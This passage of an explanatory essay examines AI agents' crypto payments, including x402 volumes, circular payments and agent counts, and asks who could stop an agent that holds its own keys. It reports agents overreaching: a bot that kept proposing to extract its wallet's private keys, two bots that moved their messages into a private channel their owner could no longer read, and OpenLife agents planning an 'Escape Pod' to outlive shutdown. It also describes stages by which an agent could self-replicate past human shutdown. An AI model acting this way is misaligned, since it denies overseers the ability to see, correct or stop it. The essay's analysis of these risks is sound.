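| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | at most $20.3 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026, Base, Solana and Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |

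The filtered figures agree surprisingly well, given their different periods and methods. They also show that few people are involved. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* gives a somewhat higher total from Visa and Artemis, and reports that about 4,000 wallets accounted for roughly 90% of the filtered spending. Visa's summary mistakenly puts the average payment at "a fraction of a cent", but $15.0 million divided by 109.6 million payments is about 14 cents. The typical payment may well be a fraction of a cent, with a few large ones raising the average.

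Ling and colleagues did the most detailed work, tracing where each wallet's money came from and where it went next. In 21% of the payments, a wallet had paid itself or the money had gone around a closed loop. In another 64%, the payer and the recipient belonged to the same cluster of wallets, usually because one source had funded them all. The remaining 15% went to recipients outside the payer's cluster.

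Some of the payments are hard to explain as purchases. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, then all stopped within the same two seconds. An operator called lnpay gave money to 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single address, and 98% of the money went back to its source. This cost $6,917, excluding network fees, which facilitators covered. Ling and colleagues make no claim about motives, but they note that public rankings list services by number of payments and that people trade some crypto tokens based on the same numbers. The number of payments began its largest sustained fall when the largest facilitator introduced its fee on 1 January 2026.

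Payments within a cluster may still reflect real business. A company that manages wallets for many customers would fund them all from one account, which on a blockchain looks much like an operator paying itself. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range for genuine spending. The upper limit, $20.3 million, includes everything they could not prove to be circular. The lower limit, $187,861, is the amount they could trace from apparently unconnected payers to services in Coinbase's public catalog. Blockchain data alone cannot narrow this range.

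Memecoin speculators also account for some of the early activity, as they did with GOAT a year earlier. The first surge in x402 payments, in October 2025, came with the launch of PING, a token that people obtained by paying through x402. Hodge also found that much of the spending in late 2025 looked like purchases of new memecoins.

### How many of the buyers are agents?

A genuine purchase doesn't have to involve an AI agent. Any programmer can write a short script that pays through x402 and leaves the same record as an agent would. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that x402 payments themselves look like any other authorized USDC transfer.

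Hodge therefore applied two tests to the $25.6 million of plausible purchases. The looser one counted any wallet whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size, on the theory that an agent shops around while a script pays the same price repeatedly. The stricter one also required months of activity, and either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. Over about 16 months, agents accounted for 7.5% of the money (about $1.9 million) on the looser test and 0.6% (about $154,000) on the stricter one. Hodge admits that these figures may be too low, because an agent built for a single job might pay one seller the same price every time.

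a16z crypto's own estimate was much higher, at $1.6 million a month in "agent-driven payments". It had removed fake trades but apparently not ordinary scripts, so the label promises more than the filter can deliver. Still, the firm deserves some credit for publishing a figure far below the $24 million a month that Bloomberg had reported from x402's own website. It wrote that companies in the field were betting on what the number would become "when agents become the default buyer".

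There are some signs of ordinary use. Chainalysis found that the largest category of spending was answers from AI models, according to FintecDaily. Grigera Naón reported that people were spending faster and repeatedly adding money to their wallets. This pattern would be expected if developers had begun to find x402 useful in their work, and it is better evidence for the investors' claims than any count of payments.

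AI agents' payments are nowhere near enough to make them crypto's main users. Forkast, citing Coinbase's figures, reports that stablecoin transfers on Base reached $19 trillion in the year to date, and that x402 handled more than 97% of agents' payments on blockchains. The x402 payments Hodge counted on three blockchains since May 2025 total less than $3 for every $1 million of those transfers. A supporter could reply that trading bots are agents too, as Stephenson assumed when he cited their $2 trillion a month. By that definition, software was already crypto's main user before chatbots had wallets, so AI agents would not be a new use for crypto.

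Hodge found that 99.6% of the money moved in USDC, and Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto*, gives 98.8%. This affects who would profit if the payments grew. A USDC token is meant to always be worth a dollar, so its holders gain nothing when agents use it more. Its issuer does gain, because it earns interest on the dollars that back the tokens. Investors can profit from that growth by owning shares in the companies that run the payment system, but the agents' memecoins that listeners bought in 2024 were not shares in those companies.

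## How the promoters answered the fear of agents nobody can stop

The investors base their case for crypto on the fact that a program with a key can spend money without anyone's approval, but this also worries people. If an agent holds the only copy of its key, it can keep its money and go on spending it after its maker wants it to stop. There is no bank that could close its account. This matters even if the agent isn't malicious, because it might be faulty, or strangers might have talked it into something, as traders did with Truth Terminal.

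Money also buys other things a program needs to keep running, such as computers, access to AI models and human help. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages by which an agent could become independent. In the first, a person pays for everything. In the second, the agent earns enough to cover its own costs, including failed attempts, but still runs on one company's computers. In the third, it rents other computers and copies itself onto them faster than people can shut the copies down. In the fourth, it also revises its own methods and code when conditions change. An agent is still easy to stop in the second stage but may not be in the third.

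### Who can still stop an agent

Whether people can stop an agent depends on who holds its key, whether anyone can freeze its money, and who supplies its computing.

A person with a copy of the key can move the agent's money elsewhere, as Ayrey could have done with Truth Terminal's, but no person can do so if only the agent's software can use the key.

Whether an agent's money can be frozen depends on which tokens it holds. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so no company can block a particular holder. The public code of the USDC smart contract lets the token's issuer, Circle, blacklist an address, after which the USDC there cannot move. The agent could still produce a valid signature with its key, but the contract would reject the transfer. Qu and colleagues write that crypto wallets "cannot be disabled at the protocol level", which is true of the wallet but not of every token in it. Nearly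 all the money that moves through x402 is USDC, so Circle could block most of that spending if somebody first identified the agents' addresses.

Computing is the most basic of the three. An agent has to run on somebody's machine, and it usually uses a model on another company's servers. Either supplier can stop the agent, however much money it has. The third stage matters so much because an agent with copies in several places doesn't depend on any one supplier.

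Peter Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, thinks finance could be a practical way to govern agents. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, an article on the bank's staff blog, he points out that payments are easy to count and pass through a few institutions that can see and block them. Regulators could make registration mandatory for wallets that agents control, cap what those wallets spend, and prepare to cut off an agent in an emergency. They could relax the rules later if the fears turned out to be exaggerated.

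Denton accepts that crypto wallets can bypass banks and card networks. But most of what an agent might want to buy is priced in ordinary money, so the exchanges that convert crypto would remain a place to intervene, as would stablecoin issuers. That seems right for now, but it will be less true if more sellers accept crypto directly, which the promoters of x402 are trying to bring about. Qu and colleagues already list services that sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency. If such services spread, an agent could more easily spend what it earns without converting it, and stopping it would depend less on exchanges and more on the power to freeze stablecoins.

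### "No Off Buttons?"

Bankless had introduced its audience to a much larger fear in 2023, when it interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI from destroying humanity. Yudkowsky thought ChatGPT was too weak to be dangerous, but he said that an AI far more intelligent than people would almost certainly kill everyone, and that there was little anyone could do about it. Adams told listeners that the conversation had left him shaken. Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on crypto, but money had a small part in his scenario, where the AI paid people who did not understand what they were helping it do.

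The subject came up again in October 2024, in the interview with Stephenson of Pantera, which ChainCatcher's *Dialogue with Pantera Research Partners* (2024) summarizes in translation. Adams wondered what would happen if somebody asked Luna to fund North Korea's missile program. Hoffman thought developers might find ways to build agents that nobody could shut down. Adams later said governments would be afraid of an AI that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk could switch off. Stephenson agreed that nobody had settled who would be liable. He also cited Yudkowsky's view that people could not rely on being able to shut down a dangerous AI anyway. This part of the episode, which Bankless titled "No Off Buttons?", lasted about two and a half of the 81 minutes.

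According to Bankless, Stephenson expected supervised, "safe" AIs from large companies to exist alongside unregulated agents on decentralized networks. This forecast may well be right, but it offers no way to stop an unregulated agent.

He also suggested that agents might police other agents. His example was an "AI guardian" that would watch a teenager's conversations with a chatbot and alert somebody if they became dangerous. Software could monitor agents' payments faster than people can, and public blockchains would give it plenty of data. But a guardian that noticed a bad payment could not spend from the other agent's wallet or switch off its computer unless somebody had given it that power, so it would need to work with a key holder, an issuer or a hosting company to prevent such payments. It would also need an owner who could correct it when it made mistakes.

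Liability is easier to settle when a court can reach the agent's maker. Qu and colleagues mention a Florida case in which a judge in 2025 let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. They suggest that an independent agent could be treated somewhat like a company, so that it could be sued and fined and courts could freeze or seize its funds. They would also keep the people who deployed it liable, since otherwise anyone could blame the software. The problem of control remains, because a court can order Circle to freeze funds but has nobody to order if the agent holds bitcoin under its own key.

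People in the industry were still asking about this almost two years after Stephenson's interview. The Block's *AI agents could make today's billion-dollar crypto hacks look like 'pennies'* (2026) reports on a panel in Wyoming that August. Ryan Kirkley, chief executive of Global Settlement Network, asked about money that an agent should not have spent: "how do you claw it back?" He called it a "fatal flaw" that people in the field acted as if agents were always good.

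### The chatbot that nobody controls

In December 2024, contributors to a16z crypto presented agents' freedom from human control as an advantage. They proposed a chatbot that would keep its keys in sealed hardware. Daniel Reynaud, who goes by Karma and helped write the proposal, explained the purpose on the firm's podcast, which StationLM's *Trends for 2025* (2025) transcribes. When a bot posts on social media, the audience cannot tell how much a person controls what it says, a problem Truth Terminal had. Sealed hardware could prove that the operator had no access to the keys. Reynaud described the goal as "freedom of speech and freedom of commerce for an AI".

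Reynaud acknowledged that this has limits, because the person who runs the computer "can still turn it off", and could also have the chatbot write a hundred posts and publish only one. To remove that person's influence, Reynaud suggested running the chatbot on a network of computers that anyone could join for pay. Only the software has the key in either setup, but on the network no single operator controls the computing. Only an issuer could then interfere with the chatbot's money, and only if the chatbot kept it in something like USDC.

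The hosts asked why it mattered whether a person was influencing the bot. Reynaud replied that the group was exploring what "the end game" might be and whether the technology could achieve it. That is reasonable for researchers to explore, but in *A few of the things we’re excited about in crypto (2025)*, Boneh, Broner and colleagues also presented the idea to entrepreneurs as a possible billion-dollar business. They gave the danger one short sentence, which said "regulatory guardrails may be necessary" as risks develop. They did not explain how a regulator would apply guardrails to a program designed to keep everyone out. A government could act against some of the people who run the computers, but the network would keep running if enough of the others stayed.

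The hardware may not be secure enough for the idea to work. Shidham warns in *TEEs, explained*, published in a16z crypto's own newsletter, that these sealed environments are "neither trustless nor decentralized" and that attackers can break into them. The chatbot might therefore be less independent than its designers hoped, but that offers little reassurance, because whoever broke in and took control of the money might be a thief.

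On the same podcast, Eddy Lazzarin of a16z crypto argued for a system of identification, saying that people dealing with somebody's agent would want to know whom it represents. The autonomous chatbot would not represent anyone, so there would be no person to identify.

### Limits that owners can choose

By 2026, a16z crypto was writing mainly about how people could keep control. Its *Agency by design* discusses "user sovereignty", whereas the chatbot proposal had called for independent software. In *Agents are starting to operate real systems*, Catalini, Crowley and colleagues describe tools that let a user write an agent's limits into a smart contract, such as what it may do with the money. The blockchain then rejects any payment that breaks the rules. This improves on telling an agent to be careful, because the limit still holds if the agent makes a mistake or somebody deceives it.

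This safeguard works only if the agent cannot get around the contract. In February 2026 the Ethereum developer Austin Griffith told Adams and Hoffman about a bot he ran with OpenClaw, a free program that gives an AI model broad access to a computer. In Bankless' *AI on Ethereum* (2026), Griffith says the bot's wallet held $10,000 from fees on a token that somebody else had launched. He restricted the bot tightly because a stranger might persuade it to send the money away. Adams later recalled another of Griffith's stories, in which the bot was asked to make payments through an ordinary wallet app but kept suggesting that it extract the private keys and store them on its own machine, because this would be faster. An agent with the full key to a wallet can ignore any limits that exist only in the app.

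Griffith also had two bots that set up a private channel to communicate more efficiently. When Hoffman asked Griffith whether he could see their messages, Griffith said he no longer had any idea what they were saying. A spending limit would cap what such bots could lose, but it wouldn't let their owner see what they were doing.

The larger weakness is that the limits are voluntary, so an owner who wants an unstoppable agent won't set them. "Know your agent" credentials are voluntary too. Shops could refuse agents that have none, which would put some pressure on other owners to get them, but an unstoppable agent needs only enough sellers who don't ask for credentials. These measures protect well against accidents by agents with responsible owners, but they do much less to prevent agents that nobody can stop.

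One of the newer proposals could make agents even harder to stop. Catalini and colleagues want a guarantee that an AI company cannot retrain an agent or change its instructions once a user has deployed it. They have good reason, since the company might otherwise turn the agent against its user. But the guarantee would also prevent the company from correcting an agent that had become dangerous, so somebody else would need the power to stop it.

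### An investor who expected crime

The most candid answer came from Haseeb Qureshi of the venture firm Dragonfly, which had just raised a $650 million crypto fund. In Bankless' *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026), released on 2 March, he argues that crypto was never well suited to people. After ten years in the industry, he still got nervous when signing a large crypto transaction, though he had never been afraid of a bank wire. People get tired and skip checks, while software can examine every address and every line of a contract.

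Qureshi thought that agents would also prefer smart contracts to legal ones. The outcome of a legal dispute depends on the court, the clauses it enforces, and the judge and jury. A smart contract is code, so an agent can work out in advance what the contract will do. Qureshi considered crypto's oldest and least user-friendly tools ideal for AI, because people used them by typing commands and language models learned from text.

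Qureshi's argument is partly right but overstated. An agent can read a contract's code and still be wrong about the prices or other outside data the contract will receive. Dragonfly itself signs a legal contract alongside a smart contract in case the code fails. Qureshi also said that an agent "never skips a step", yet later in the episode he described one that tried to send a beggar about $300 and sent roughly $40,000. He expected many more such mistakes.

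Qureshi predicted that large companies would offer cautious products. ChatGPT might find a rug for a customer, who would have to approve the purchase and would probably pay by card. He expected OpenAI to avoid anything riskier for about five years because of its legal liability. Meanwhile, he thought, hobbyists would give open-source agents stablecoin wallets, let them pay one another, and treat the losses as a cost of doing business.

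Adams thought crypto would be in "a great place" if the experimental track grew as the early internet had, but he was not sure it would be if the big laboratories' products took over. Bankless and its guests therefore had a financial reason to hope that the experimental track, which had less supervision, would win.

Hoffman distinguished between agents that operate a wallet for somebody, agents that act for somebody within limits, and agents that mostly work for themselves. He wondered whether an economy of agents working for themselves was too grandiose an idea, but called it "a very fun Wild West future that I am hopeful emerges". Qureshi answered that an AI making money for itself in cyberspace was probably "a pretty dystopian outcome", although he thought some such agents were inevitable.

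Qureshi argued that an agent running on, say, Anthropic's model would struggle to find work, because customers could buy the same model from Anthropic and would have no reason to pay extra for the agent. If it tried trading, a firm such as Jane Street could run thousands of copies with faster connections and take the profit first. It could start a business, but without unusual experience it would have the same ideas as every other copy. Unlike a person, however, an agent can't be jailed, so he concluded that its clearest advantage is in crime, such as scams and hacking.

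The argument about jobs is good but not conclusive. Businesses resell things their customers could buy directly, because customers pay for convenience or reputation. An agent also only has to cover its costs, and competition tends to push prices toward costs rather than below them. Still, an agent with so little margin would not survive many mistakes.

The argument about crime also has a gap. If an agent can profit from fraud, criminals can run thousands of copies and keep the proceeds, just as Jane Street can with trading agents. An independent agent's only advantage is that the threat of arrest doesn't deter it. The people who launched it can still go to prison, and the companies that host it or issue its money can still cut it off. Qureshi is most persuasive about an agent whose maker is unknown and whose suppliers don't check who their customers are. Qu and colleagues reach a similar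 conclusion for a different reason. They warn that an agent under constant pressure to earn might drift into illegal work because it pays better, even if nobody intended that. They think good safety training would make this less likely but could not rule it out.

Adams replied that an agent might need only a slight push, like a snowball at the top of a hill. Somebody could tell it to build tools and charge other agents for them, and many such agents trading together might become fairly independent. Qureshi conceded that this could work eventually. The conversation then turned to how soon it might happen, and nobody asked how to stop the agents that committed crimes.

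Qureshi's pessimism is more credible because it did not help him sell anything. He even told listeners that if agents became major users of crypto, there might not be "that much to invest into". But he did not propose a remedy, and he still thought more agents would be good for crypto.

### Has any agent paid its own way?

Adams's example of what might soon be possible was Conway, a project by Sigil Wen. On the project page, Wen promises an agent with "No human operator required" and adds, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), thousands of these agents were running in February 2026 and used up $1,000 in server credits within minutes. This spending doesn't show that the agents could earn money. Wen also announced on the project page that he had bought more servers, so a person was supplying the computing.

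Wen argued that it was safer to develop autonomous AI openly than behind closed doors. Outsiders can learn more from an open project, but they can also copy it, and publishing the code doesn't help anyone stop an agent that is already running. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin criticized Conway for lengthening the "feedback distance between humans and AIs", as StationLM puts it in a podcast summary. The longer an agent runs before a person checks the results, the more harm a mistake can do.

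The best evidence comes from an experiment in Japan, reported in *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave six agents $600 each and let them run until the money was gone. They also removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. The agents became much more active on their own initiative, but none earned enough to continue. From 9 May the researchers kept them going with an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, after 85 days, an agent called sami sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5, the first money any of them had earned outside an assigned task.

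Sami's own blog, samiopenlife, gives different figures, with $2,370 spent and $50 earned in 79 days. The spending figure is exactly $30 a day, so it looks like a daily budget multiplied by time rather than a record of spending, and the researchers' account is more reliable. Sami lost money by either count. According to the blog, earning money was hard because one publishing platform suspended the agent's account and a marketplace for agents rejected every bid it made.

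People could halt the OpenLife agents at any time, and Masumori and colleagues saw no attempts to escape. They caution that this doesn't guarantee safety, since the experiment was so contained. The agents did devise an "Escape Pod" plan to move an encrypted copy of an agent to another computer once the other agents agreed that its original computer had failed. The plan was meant for breakdowns, but it shows that the agents came up with the idea of surviving a shutdown without being assigned it.

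As of late 2026, there is no well-documented case of an agent that covers its own costs without human help, though the most careful evidence ends in June. When Qu and colleagues explained the absence of such agents in April, they cited the Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance projects on which the best agent had succeeded 2.5% of the time in October 2025. Models have improved quickly since April, but even a high score would not show that an agent could support itself, because the test assigns the projects. An independent agent would also have to find customers, and Masumori and colleagues found that models were much worse at choosing work that would keep them running than at doing work they were given.
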